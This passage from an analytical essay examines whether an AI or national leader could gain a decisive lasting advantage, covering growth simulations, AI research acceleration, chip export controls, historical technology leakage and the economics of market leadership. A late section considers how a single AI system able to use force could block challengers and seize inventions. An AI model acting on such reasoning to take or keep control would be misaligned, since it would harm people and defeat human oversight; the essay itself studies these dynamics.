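Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader began with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The gaps eventually closed in about 20% of simulations, however long the head start was.

About half the runs reached a hundredfold income gap within twenty years. The share ranged from 39% with a three-month head start and slow investment to 62% with a two-year head start and fast investment. In the other runs with growing gaps, the leader's income was on average only about 30% above the follower's after twenty years. A leader could therefore meet the formal test for a decisive economic advantage for two decades without becoming dominant.

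Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had self-improvement, meaning a positive *a*, and these took about ten years on average to reach it. The other 82 generally took longer. The loop through income and hardware drove 80 of them, and the flywheel alone drove only two. A flywheel usually runs into a hardware shortage as deployment grows.

Sytsma then asked what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. One policy, full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains to slow both its research and its deployment. (In the chip controls now in force, the leader restricts the follower.) In its strong form, this policy averted a hundredfold gap in 11.5% of the runs with self-improvement and 92.8% of those without. Where it failed, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-improvement and 6.9 years without. A milder policy of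 keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, even in its strong form, averted the gap in only 0.8% of runs with self-improvement and 19.3% of those without. Strong denial worked more often when it began while the gap was still small, averting the hundredfold gap in about a quarter of the cases with self-improvement.

### How much the assumptions decide

These results depend heavily on *a*. Sytsma sampled it uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of runs. Those runs must all diverge, because nothing else in the model subtracts from the technology gap. The finding that about 80% of runs diverge therefore results mostly from the range chosen for one parameter.

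The published totals can be split roughly by the sign of *a*. Of about 2,500 runs in which *a* was positive, 1,942 (78%) reached a hundredfold gap. Of about 1,500 in which it was negative, more than half converged and only 82 (about 5%) reached a hundredfold gap. Someone who thought *a* had a 10% chance of being positive, and who kept all the other ranges, would expect a hundredfold gap about 13% of the time instead of half the time. Because the results depend so much on this assumption, there is good reason to follow Sytsma's warning against reading them as forecasts.

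The other ranges matter too. Sytsma drew β and ρ from 0 to 1 because there are no data on them. Their product averages 0.25, while *ab* can't exceed 0.108 when both are negative. With plentiful hardware, about six in seven draws would diverge even without self-improvement. The flywheel's condition isn't hard to meet, but the flywheel is rare in the results because hardware shortages interrupt it.

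Sytsma bases the upper limit of 0.50 for *a* on an estimate by Eth and Davidson that AI software doubles in effectiveness every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. If automated research made this four times faster for the leader alone, the leader would gain an extra 4.2 a year. Sytsma assumes that half of this matters for the economy and that a quarter of the speed-up survives copying, which leaves about 0.53. But Davidson was most unsure about how much survives copying. If only a twentieth survived, the limit would be about 0.1.

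The calculation also seems to mix up two quantities. It gives the speed at which the leader pulls away, whereas *a* is that speed divided by the existing gap. The two are equal only when the gap is 1, meaning the leader is 2.7 times ahead. At a steady speed of 0.53 a year, a leader that far ahead would take about seven years to get a hundred times ahead. With *a* at 0.50, it would take about three years, because the speed would grow with the gap.

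The finding that denial rarely works against self-improvement has a similar weakness. Strong denial lowers *a* by just 0.06, so it can turn a positive value negative only in the lowest 12% of the positive range. The simulations don't show whether a government could lower *a* by more, for example by cutting off most of a rival's chips.

Finally, *a* stays constant however large the gap becomes. A follower a hundred times behind has far more to copy than one 10% behind, and countries that start far behind have often grown fastest. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would level off at a very large but finite size instead of growing forever. That gap might still be large enough for the leader to take control.

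### Faster progress at the frontier

Recent data from AI companies might seem to show that *a* is already positive. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released figures on the pretraining loss of the company's models. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Across 13 models, the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now gives a range of four to ten times,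 depending on how one fits the trend.

AI that speeds up AI research could produce such a break, but so could a backlog of unapplied research. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. The figures fit this account fairly well. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If gw is right, much of the speed-up was OpenAI catching up with where it could have been, and the faster pace may not last.

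The loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Techkoll reports that broader indexes of capability show no break at the same time.

Better evidence for self-improvement comes from Anthropic. METR staff found that capabilities there advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI automation probably accounts for most of why the faster pace has continued. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that software progress must have become two to three times faster to double overall progress, since computing power also contributes. Using that speed-up in Sytsma's calculation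 instead of the assumed factor of four would give an upper limit for *a* of about 0.18 to 0.35, but the result would still depend on the guess that a quarter of the speed-up survives copying.

That guess is about the gap between a leader and a follower, but both of METR's findings are about single companies. A company can speed up without gaining on its rivals if they speed up too. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores on Epoch AI's capability index. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and it took the lead. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, and it caught up and went ahead. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic sped up because it made the same advance a year later, not because AI was doing research.

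If so, the feedback that would make *a* positive did not keep OpenAI ahead. But this is only one comparison, between American companies whose staff can change jobs and whose models anyone can study. Copying between hostile blocs might be slower. Estimating *a* would require measuring the gap between the same leader and follower in the same way at several dates. Pretraining losses don't provide this because companies use different data and divide up text differently.

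A faster frontier can still widen a gap even if followers copy as quickly as before, as in Davidson's formula, where the lag was a constant fifty years. Suppose a follower is always four months behind OpenAI's pretraining. Its loss would be about 0.007 higher than OpenAI's at the old pace and about 0.052 higher at the new pace. To keep the difference at 0.007, the follower would have to cut its delay to about seventeen days.

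## Keeping rivals from copying a technology

A leader that wants to stay months or years ahead has to stop its rivals from learning what it knows. Technology can spread in several ways, and each is hard to block.

| How a lead leaks | Example | What blocking it costs the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Products on sale | A rival takes a chip apart, or trains its own AI on the answers of a model it pays to use | Revenue, and customers who turn to competitors |
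| Published results | A paper shows rivals which approach works | Corrections and improvements from outsiders, and staff who want public credit |
| People who move | An engineer takes a job abroad | Higher pay, fewer foreign recruits and less freedom for staff |
| Espionage | The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave atomic bomb designs to the Soviet Union | Vetting staff and separating teams, which slows research |
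| Independent rediscovery | A rival's scientists find the same thing themselves | Lost sales of the tools or materials that rivals would need |

Secrecy does nothing to prevent rediscovery. A leader can only slow it down by limiting rivals' access to something they need, such as uranium for a bomb or computer chips for AI.

### Britain's textile machines

Britain led the world in textile machinery in the late 18th century and tried to keep the machines and the people who understood them at home. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes John Holker, a Catholic rebel from near Manchester who spent decades working for the French government, collecting samples of English products and tools and persuading skilled workers to move to France. Parliament responded with a series of bans. According to the BBC's *Industrial espionage*, laws of 1774 forbade textile workers to travel to America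 and prohibited anyone from taking textile machines or plans out of England.

Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning frame in 1769. Twenty years later Samuel Slater, a former apprentice of one of Arkwright's partners, sailed to the United States posing as a farm worker. He carried no drawings, but by the end of 1790 he had rebuilt the machines from memory in Rhode Island. The Boston merchant Francis Cabot Lowell toured British mills from 1810 to 1812, memorised how the power looms worked, and had one running in Massachusetts by 1814. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, began building wool-spinning machines in what is now Belgium in 1799. His son's factory, founded in 1817, became one of the largest machine works in Europe.

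British customs officers could not detect the knowledge that emigrating workers carried in their heads, and they often missed smuggled machines too. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) uses government records to show that the bans became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time, despite the officials' ingenuity. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post on Jeremy's research, mentions that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance. Parliament let skilled workers emigrate from 1824 but kept controls on machinery exports until 1843, so in the years between, a mechanic could legally go to France and build a spinning machine there but might not be allowed to ship one.

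The bans also hurt British industry. In *On the Exportation of Machinery*, the mathematician Charles Babbage complained in the 1830s that they sacrificed the people who made machines to protect the manufacturers who used them. The bans also shielded foreign machine builders such as the Cockerills from much of their British competition. They delayed copying, but it is unclear by how long. Twenty-one years passed between Arkwright's patent and Slater's mill, but the United States was a young country with little industry and a war to fight, and would have taken some of that time anyway. Even after other countries copied the machines, Britain remained the largest cotton manufacturer for most of the 19th century.

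### Denial that lasted longer

Venice dominated the making of fine mirrors for about 150 years, even though emigrants took the secret of clear Venetian glass to Antwerp and London in the 16th century. It had moved its furnaces to the island of Murano in 1291 and soon forbade glassmakers to leave. It also rewarded them well and even let their daughters marry into the nobility. In 1665 Louis XIV's minister Colbert lured some of Murano's mirror makers to Paris, and by 1684 France could fill the Hall of Mirrors at Versailles with its own glass. The craft was easier to protect because only a small number of people in one place knew it, and others could hardly learn it without them.

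From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated limits on selling militarily useful technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom. Soviet planners chose to copy the System/360, a family of computers that IBM had announced in 1964. The first copies appeared in 1972, when IBM was already selling the next generation. The Soviet Union never caught up in computing, although central planning was probably to blame for much of that. CoCom depended on every member to enforce its rules. In the early 1980s, a Japanese and a Norwegian company used false paperwork to sell the Soviet navy's suppliers advanced machines for shaping submarine propellers.

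CoCom was fairly cheap for the West, which sold little advanced technology to the Soviet Union anyway. Wilse-Samson points out in *High Technology Competition* that China is different because its supply chains are closely tied to American industry.

### American controls on AI chips

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. These controls withhold the machines that a rival needs to build and run AI, rather than hiding how it works. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* notes that the government expanded them in October 2023 and again in December 2024. Since then, the policy has changed direction several times.

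- **January 2025.** The Biden administration issued a rule on AI chip exports worldwide. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) infers that one aim was to concentrate the training of the largest models in the United States and trusted partner countries. The Trump administration later said it would not enforce the rule.
- **April 2025.** Washington blocked the H20, a chip that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had made to comply with earlier limits. It reversed course within months. Former officials from Trump's first term called the reversal "a strategic misstep", according to Phenomenal World (2025).
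- **January 2026.** Washington began to license the more powerful H200 case by case, with a 25% tariff, and approved sales to ten Chinese companies.
- **November 2026.** The Commerce Department restricted the use of overseas data centres by Chinese companies, and Nvidia disclosed that it had stopped shipping the H200 to China.

China itself obstructed the H200 sales. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

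The November rule addresses a loophole that let Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia or Thailand when they couldn't import them. Data centres abroad that supply a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China now have 90 days to obtain an American licence, as AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) explains. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. The rule took effect on November 19, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that it makes it harder for chip designers without US approval to have advanced chips made at foreign factories.

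Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought into China. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, a range too wide to show whether smuggling is a minor problem or a major source of supply. The American Action Forum says that officials can't track AI chips at scale and buyers can hide behind subsidiaries and intermediaries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China, on its trade blacklist. Megaspeed says it complies with the law.

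Chinese companies also stocked up on chips before restrictions began. DeepSeek trained R1 on the H800, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China after the 2022 US export rule. The US banned its sale to China a year later.

China's own chips are improving but remain well behind. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. SMIC used older equipment, and many of the chips in each batch were reportedly defective. In a 2026 paper for the Hudson Institute, David Feith estimates that Nvidia's leading AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

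### The gap between American and Chinese models

China lags much less in AI models than in chips. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors but only at parity with China in AI models. On Epoch AI's capability index, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

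Other measures give the gap as a percentage of test scores. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October.

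These percentages can understate the gap between the two sides, because models of quite different ability can get similar scores on easy tests. In a British-American test of hacking ability in July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

A gap in months is easier to interpret, but it depends on how we measure it, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Suppose the leader releases a model that scores 100 in January and one that scores 110 in July, and the follower releases one that scores 105 in December. The follower is eleven months behind if we count from the January model, five if we count from the July model, and eight if we draw a straight line between those two models' scores and count from when it reaches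 105.

Copying helps explain how China's AI models can be so close to America's despite much weaker chips. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' answers, a practice called distillation. Distillation can let a Chinese company benefit from American chips it is not allowed to buy, which is why Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that the practice could undercut the chip controls.

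### Delay, cost and the incentive to become independent

Export controls can delay a rival's progress. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind American ones, only two months more than Epoch AI's average gap since 2023.

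Controls can also make progress more expensive without making it slower. A company with weaker chips can sometimes build the same model by using more chips, electricity and engineers' time. The model might come out on schedule, but the company would have fewer resources left for research or for serving customers. Comparing the best models would not show this effect.

The rival also gains a reason to stop depending on the leader. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the tighter US chip rules to cause short-term shortages and strengthen Beijing's motive for developing its own advanced chips. If China succeeds, the United States loses chip sales and the ability to impose a shortage later.

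Supporters of controls think the delay matters most. Feith argues that computing power is likely to decide the contest, and that controls are a significant reason Chinese chips are falling further behind. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls as half of a strategy whose other half is building up computing power at home and with partners. Even a short delay could be decisive if self-improving AI is close. In Sytsma's simulations, however, denial rarely stopped a self-improving leader from pulling away.

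Opponents think the controls will make the United States lose its lead. ITIF (2025) points out that the H20 ban cost Nvidia $5.5 billion, and that American firms need foreign sales to pay for their next products. In 2019 Huawei relied on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make its AI chip, but it has since turned to Chinese manufacturing. The Cipher Brief cites DeepSeek's R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 without the best chips, as a sign that efficient methods can make up for poor hardware. R1 is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the H800s it was trained on were still good chips.

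Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies. In one, Chinese companies can rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In the other, Washington strictly enforces its controls and stops licensing the H200.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
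|---|---|---|---|
| Rented access | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If the opponents are completely right, and China's chip industry grows quickly under strict enforcement but slowly under rented access, the American advantage in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. In every other case, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead. On these estimates, the backlash could at most cancel the benefit of controls by 2030. Controls might become counterproductive later if an independent Chinese industry kept growing faster than one that had to compete with Nvidia.

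It is also doubtful how much of China's drive for independence comes from the controls. China set targets for producing its own chips years before 2022, and in 2026 it turned away H200s that Washington was willing to let it buy. Beijing may have learned from past controls not to rely on American suppliers, but lifting the controls now would not necessarily restore its trust. The controls have therefore probably given the United States more time, but they have not produced a lasting lead in models.

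### Keeping the best systems secret

An AI company could go further and never sell or publish its best systems. Rivals could not then train on the systems' answers or learn from a launch which methods worked, and would have to rely on spies, departing employees and their own discoveries. Even delaying release could extend the company's lead. Suppose rivals match each model seven months after its release, and the company starts using every new model privately for six months before releasing it. If rivals learn only from released models, the company's real lead grows from seven months to thirteen.

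The company would give up the revenue that pays for chips and research, and the chance to learn from millions of users. Davidson notes in his Forethought essay that if a government imposed this policy on all American AI companies, they could lose business to Chinese ones. A company could reduce the loss by selling older models and using its newest ones for its own research, but it could still lose customers to competitors that sell better models.

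Secrecy might also gain little time. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a practical form of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented essentially the same method in 1977 and founded a successful company on it.

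## Why market leaders persist or are replaced

A leader whose methods everyone knows can still stay ahead by inventing the next product first or by making any challenge unprofitable. Economists have long disagreed about whether a newcomer or the incumbent (the firm or power that currently leads) has more reason to invent that product.

### What each side stands to gain

Suppose a monopolist earns 60 a year from its product, and a new product that made the old one worthless would earn 100. The monopolist would gain only 40 by inventing it, because the new profits would replace the old ones. A newcomer would gain all 100, so it has reason to try harder. Economists call this the replacement effect.

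The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that the effect holds for inventions that reduce production costs, whether the savings are small or large. A monopolist keeps its price high and sells less than a competitive industry would, so a saving of $1 per unit applies to fewer units. If it sells half as much, a very small saving per unit is worth about half as much to it.

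Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent anything in its market, so it would go on earning 60 if it did nothing. He regarded a temporary monopoly that newcomers could challenge as closer to competition.

Twenty years later, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered a monopolist and a newcomer who both want the patent on a new product. Suppose the monopolist would earn 100 if it won. If the newcomer won, the two would compete, and the monopolist would earn 30 and the newcomer 40. The monopolist would therefore pay up to 70 for the patent (100 minus 30), while the newcomer would pay at most 40. The difference of 30 equals the profit the two firms would lose by competing, because competition would lower prices and reduce their combined profit from 100 to 70. Economists call the monopolist's stronger incentive the efficiency effect.

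Gilbert explains in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006) that the result depends on several assumptions, including that the highest spender is nearly certain to get the patent and that there is no other way into the market. If there were three ways in and each cost 40 to block, blocking all three would cost 120, more than the monopoly earns.

For the monopoly to end, the newcomer must also be unable to sell its patent. *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (Salant, 1982) showed that if patents can be sold, a newcomer who is better at research always wins the race. In the example, the monopolist could then keep its monopoly by buying the patent for between 40 and 70, and both firms would be better off than if they competed.

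### How the two effects combine

The balance depends on how far the new product displaces the old one and how likely a rival is to succeed. Suppose again that the incumbent earns 60 now and would earn 100 if it invented the new product. If a rival invented it instead, the incumbent would keep 30 if some customers still wanted the old product, and nothing if none did.

| The new product | Newcomer's gain | Incumbent's gain if rivals cannot succeed | Incumbent's gain if rivals have a 50% chance | Incumbent's gain if rivals are certain to succeed |
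|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the old one worthless | 100 | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| Competes with the old one | 40 | 40 | 55 | 70 |

An incumbent gains as much as a newcomer from a new product that makes the old one worthless only if someone is certain to invent it anyway. If the old product keeps some of its value, the incumbent gains at least as much as the newcomer, and more if it faces a rival.

*Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Jennifer Reinganum, 1982) analyses a race in which spending more on research improves a firm's chances but doesn't guarantee success. It finds that an incumbent spends less than a newcomer on an invention that would make the incumbent's product worthless. The incumbent is in less of a hurry because it keeps collecting its old profits until somebody succeeds. In 1985 Reinganum extended the argument to a series of inventions, in which each winner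 becomes the next incumbent and then invests less than its challengers. If, for example, the incumbent has a 2% chance a year of making the next breakthrough and each of five challengers has a 4% chance, one of the challengers will make it first about ten times out of eleven.

An incumbent may try harder than a newcomer to develop a new product if its old one would remain a good substitute. Gilbert mentions plausible numerical examples in which the incumbent invests more than twice as fast. According to *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation* (Moresi and Schwartz, 2023), even a monopolist with no rivals to fear can gain more than a newcomer from a product that suits different tastes, but not from one that is simply of higher quality.

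Some economists doubt that the replacement effect holds back incumbents in open markets. Cozzi (2007) argues in *The Arrow Effect under Competitive R&D* that if many firms are doing research, the incumbent's product will become obsolete just as soon whether or not the incumbent joins in, so it loses nothing by trying to replace its own product. Etro goes further in *Innovation by Leaders*, finding that when anyone can enter a patent race, an incumbent that can commit to its research spending has more reason to invest than any outsider. On his account, a market whose leader keeps changing must have hidden barriers to entry.

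### When a head start ends the race

In Reinganum's model, past research doesn't improve a firm's chances today. But if experience counts and progress is predictable, a small lead can end the race. Suppose an invention takes ten steps, each costing the same, and the leader has completed four while the follower has completed three. Because the leader can match every step the follower takes, the follower will drop out unless it can jump ahead, according to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. The leader can slow down once it is alone.

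Luck makes it harder for the leader to shut out its rivals. Gilbert describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski (2003) in which the leader sometimes relies on what it already knows and cuts its spending, while the follower spends more and catches up. If AI progress comes predictably from more chips, it looks like the ten-step race and favours whoever has the most chips. Followers have a better chance of catching up if progress depends on new ideas.

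### What else protects a lead

Incumbents have advantages besides research. One is the network effect, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh give the example of Microsoft's DOS, an operating system for early personal computers, in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). IBM's backing led customers to expect that others would choose DOS, so they chose it too. Eventually, better systems such as Apple's could not win much of the market.

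Large firms can also spread their costs over more customers. A research bill of $1 billion comes to $10 per customer for a firm with 100 million customers, but $100 for a firm with 10 million. The larger firm also learns more from its customers, much as the leading bloc in Sytsma's model learns from using AI more widely.

Switching costs also protect a lead. If changing suppliers costs a customer $50, a rival's product has to be more than $50 better. Shapiro (2012) points out in *Competition and Innovation* that switching costs weaken the motive to innovate, because an innovator can win few customers from its rivals. A well-protected leader may therefore stop improving and still keep its place until something lets customers avoid those costs.

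Finally, an incumbent can buy its challengers. Disney bought Pixar after computer animation began to replace hand-drawn animation. But advantages of scale can become burdens when technology changes. Borders, a chain of very large bookshops, needed nearly all its customers to cover its fixed costs, and it could no longer cover those costs once Amazon began to take customers away.

### Christensen's explanation

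Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, thought that well-run firms often fail because they do what good managers recommend. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018), in *Disruptive Innovation*, trace the idea to his study of companies that made disk drives. His account of how a leader falls runs roughly as follows:

1. The leader improves its product faster than customers' needs grow, until many customers have more than they can use.
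2. A newcomer offers something worse by the usual standards but cheaper or more convenient. It sells to the least demanding customers, or to people who previously bought nothing.
3. The leader ignores the newcomer, because its own best customers don't want the new product and the profit margins are low.
4. The new product improves until the leader's customers want it as well.

In the disk drive industry, established firms usually led innovations that increased storage capacity, which their customers wanted, while newcomers led the introduction of smaller and lighter drives. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2011) uses data from the same industry to measure how much incumbents slow down because they fear replacing their own products and how much they speed up because they want to keep rivals out.

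A technology can threaten one firm and help another. The internet threatened shops, but catalogue retailers could use it to do more of what they already did. Christensen and colleagues think a leader can often survive by setting up a separate unit that is free to pursue the new product in its own way. In one study of newspapers moving online, the newspaper that kept its lead had set up such a unit from the start.

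King and Baatartogtokh tested the theory on 77 cases that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had used as examples, asking at least one expert about each. The experts thought incumbents had been steadily improving their products in 53 cases, had overshot customers' needs in 17, could have responded but did not in 47, and had floundered in 48. Only seven cases had all four features.

Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) objects that this is a very literal reading of the theory. The objection is partly right, since a leader can overlook a cheap rival even if its own product never exceeded what its customers needed. Christensen's failed predictions are harder to excuse. He expected 1.8-inch disk drives to displace 2.5-inch ones, and ultrasound to displace X-rays and other radiation-based medical imaging, but neither happened.

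Many of the 77 cases also had simpler explanations. In at least 40% of them, according to King and Baatartogtokh, changing conditions had given large-scale operations a bigger advantage. In at least 30%, newcomers outnumbered incumbents in a rush to find the best new business. If 5 old firms and 45 new ones are all equally likely to find it, a new firm will do so nine times out of ten, even if no old firm makes a mistake.

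### Challenging a firm and challenging a ruler

Suppose the incumbent were a single AI system that was willing to replace its own products and could use force. It would have no sales managers whose bonuses depended on the old product and no need to please its most profitable customers, so it could invest in a technology that was still poor but likely to improve. Much of Christensen's explanation of why leading firms are replaced would not apply, although the system might still misjudge which technologies would improve.

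Part of the replacement effect would remain even without any attachment to old products, because an agent that already has 60 gains only 40 by reaching 100. A ruler with secure control of a country gains little from better weapons unless somebody else might get them first, whereas a rebel could gain the whole country. A ruler that sees no threat might therefore let its technology stagnate, like Arrow's monopolist. One that expects a serious challenge has as strong a motive to improve its technology as the challenger does, since it would lose everything if the challenger won.

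Force would also make it cheaper to keep challengers out. In the earlier example, a firm had to spend 120 to block three ways into its market. A ruler that could ban each line of research at a cost of 5 would spend only 15, if it could find out who was breaking the bans. The ruler could also reduce the number of challengers, and so remove the advantage that newcomers get from trying many things at once.

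Salant's newcomer could sell its patent because a court would make the buyer pay. No court can compel a sovereign, so it could take the invention without paying. People who expected this would have less reason to invent, or would keep their inventions secret.

Challengers rely on institutions that the incumbent doesn't control. Courts enforce their contracts and patents, and competition law limits what the incumbent may do to exclude them. Shapiro notes that modern capital markets, including venture capital, have eroded the advantage that large firms once had in funding research. But Segal and Whinston's *Antitrust in Innovative Industries* shows that restricting how incumbents treat entrants raises a newcomer's early profits while lowering what it can expect to earn if it becomes the incumbent.

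Challengers to a sovereign would lack the legal protection that challengers to a dominant firm have. The sovereign could overrule the courts, cancel contracts and seize the money of anyone who financed the challenge. Rates of turnover among firms may therefore overstate how often a sovereign would lose power.

The law also protects incumbent firms from force. Apple could not send soldiers to seize Microsoft's offices, but a ruler's enemies can attempt a coup. A firm can survive losing its main market, too. When digital cameras replaced film, Fujifilm applied its knowledge of chemicals to coatings and cosmetics. A deposed ruler may be imprisoned or killed, so rulers have more reason than firms to fight to the end.

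The comparison with firms fits a hegemon better than a singleton, because a hegemon's challengers can have their own courts, banks and armies, while a singleton's challengers have nowhere outside its control to organise.

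## How often technology leaders have been overtaken

Leading brands rarely lose first place in any given year, but many lose it over decades. Golder, Irwin and Mitra (2013), in *Long-Term Market Leadership Persistence*, searched archives for the brand with the largest market share in 125 kinds of product, in seven different years between 1921 and 2010. The time it took for half the leaders to lose their place ranged from 12 to 52 years, depending on the period and the kind of product. If the yearly risk of losing first place were constant, it would be 5.6% for the 12-year figure and 1.3% for the 52-year figure. A leader would have a 0.3% chance of staying first for a century at the higher risk and 26% at the lower one.

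Brands of food and household supplies kept their lead longest. According to the Tuck School of Business's *A Few Words On…Brand Leadership*, Golder expects a leader to keep its position for 11 to 16 years in a mature market and for a shorter time in technology.

Brand leaders that lose first place seldom regain it. Tuck School of Business' *For Fallen Brand Leaders, an Uphill Climb* reports that 330 of the 500 leaders in the data kept their place, and that a former leader regained first place only 18 times. That is 4% of all the cases, but 11% of the 170 in which the lead changed hands.

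### Being first and being biggest

The first company to sell a new kind of product usually doesn't lead the market for long. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) used old books and magazines to identify the pioneer in 36 markets, from sewing machines to video games. Sales under the pioneer's brand name had ended in 47% of these markets, and the pioneer still led in only four (11%). In the 16 markets that began after the Second World War, pioneers led for a median of five years.

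Earlier researchers found that almost half of pioneers led their markets. They used databases that left out failed firms and relied on the survivors' accounts of their own past. In one database, 52% of firms called themselves pioneers. About 30 companies were already making copying machines when Xerox, which people often remember as the first, launched its own in 1959.

Golder and Tellis also studied early leaders, the firms with the largest share when a market began to grow quickly. On average, these firms entered 13 years after the pioneer. At the time of the study, 53% still led their markets and only 8% had failed. In durable goods, where technology changed more, 67% of pioneers had failed, but 61% of early leaders still led.

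Golder and Tellis credit early leaders with spotting an opportunity and committing large resources to it. But a firm that leads a growing market has already shown it can make and sell the product well, so the comparison can't separate the benefits of size from those of skill. Some of the leaders listed in the study have since fallen, including IBM in personal computers and Kodak in cameras.

### Leads that last by luck

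A company can stay ahead for many years without being better than its rivals. Suppose a leader's market share is 10 percentage points above its closest rival's, and the gap is equally likely to grow or shrink by 2 points each year. The leader has a 79% chance of staying ahead throughout the next fifteen years.

In *Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate* (2007), the economist John Sutton compares 45 Japanese manufacturing industries over 23 years with a random process like this one. If fewer leaders are overtaken than chance predicts, something may be protecting them. In a 2004 version of the paper, the second-largest firm overtook the leader within fifteen years in 11 industries. Chance predicted 14.7, with a 95% range of 9.4 to 18.9, so 11 is low but within the range. When Sutton repeated the test from four different starting dates, two of the results fell outside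 the range. He concludes that leaders in this sample lasted somewhat longer than chance would predict, but doubts that a single cause explains it.

Cash registers and margarine, two of his industries, show why. Cash registers changed from electromechanical to electronic machines and then to computer networks, and market shares swung wildly as one firm after another gained a technical advantage. Margarine makers also launched new products constantly, but rivals copied successes so quickly that market shares hardly moved. Fast copying can therefore protect a leader, as long as the leader copies as well as its challengers do.

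No company that entered one of the 45 markets during the period overtook the leader. But Sutton could include only industries with a long, consistent record, which probably excluded many young industries where newcomers have the best chance.

Kato and Honjo (2009), in *The persistence of market leadership*, found that Japanese market leaders kept their position for 20 years on average from 1975. Leadership lasted longer in capital-intensive industries and was less secure in research-intensive ones. Frontier AI is both, so it is hard to predict which pattern it will follow.

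### Disk drives

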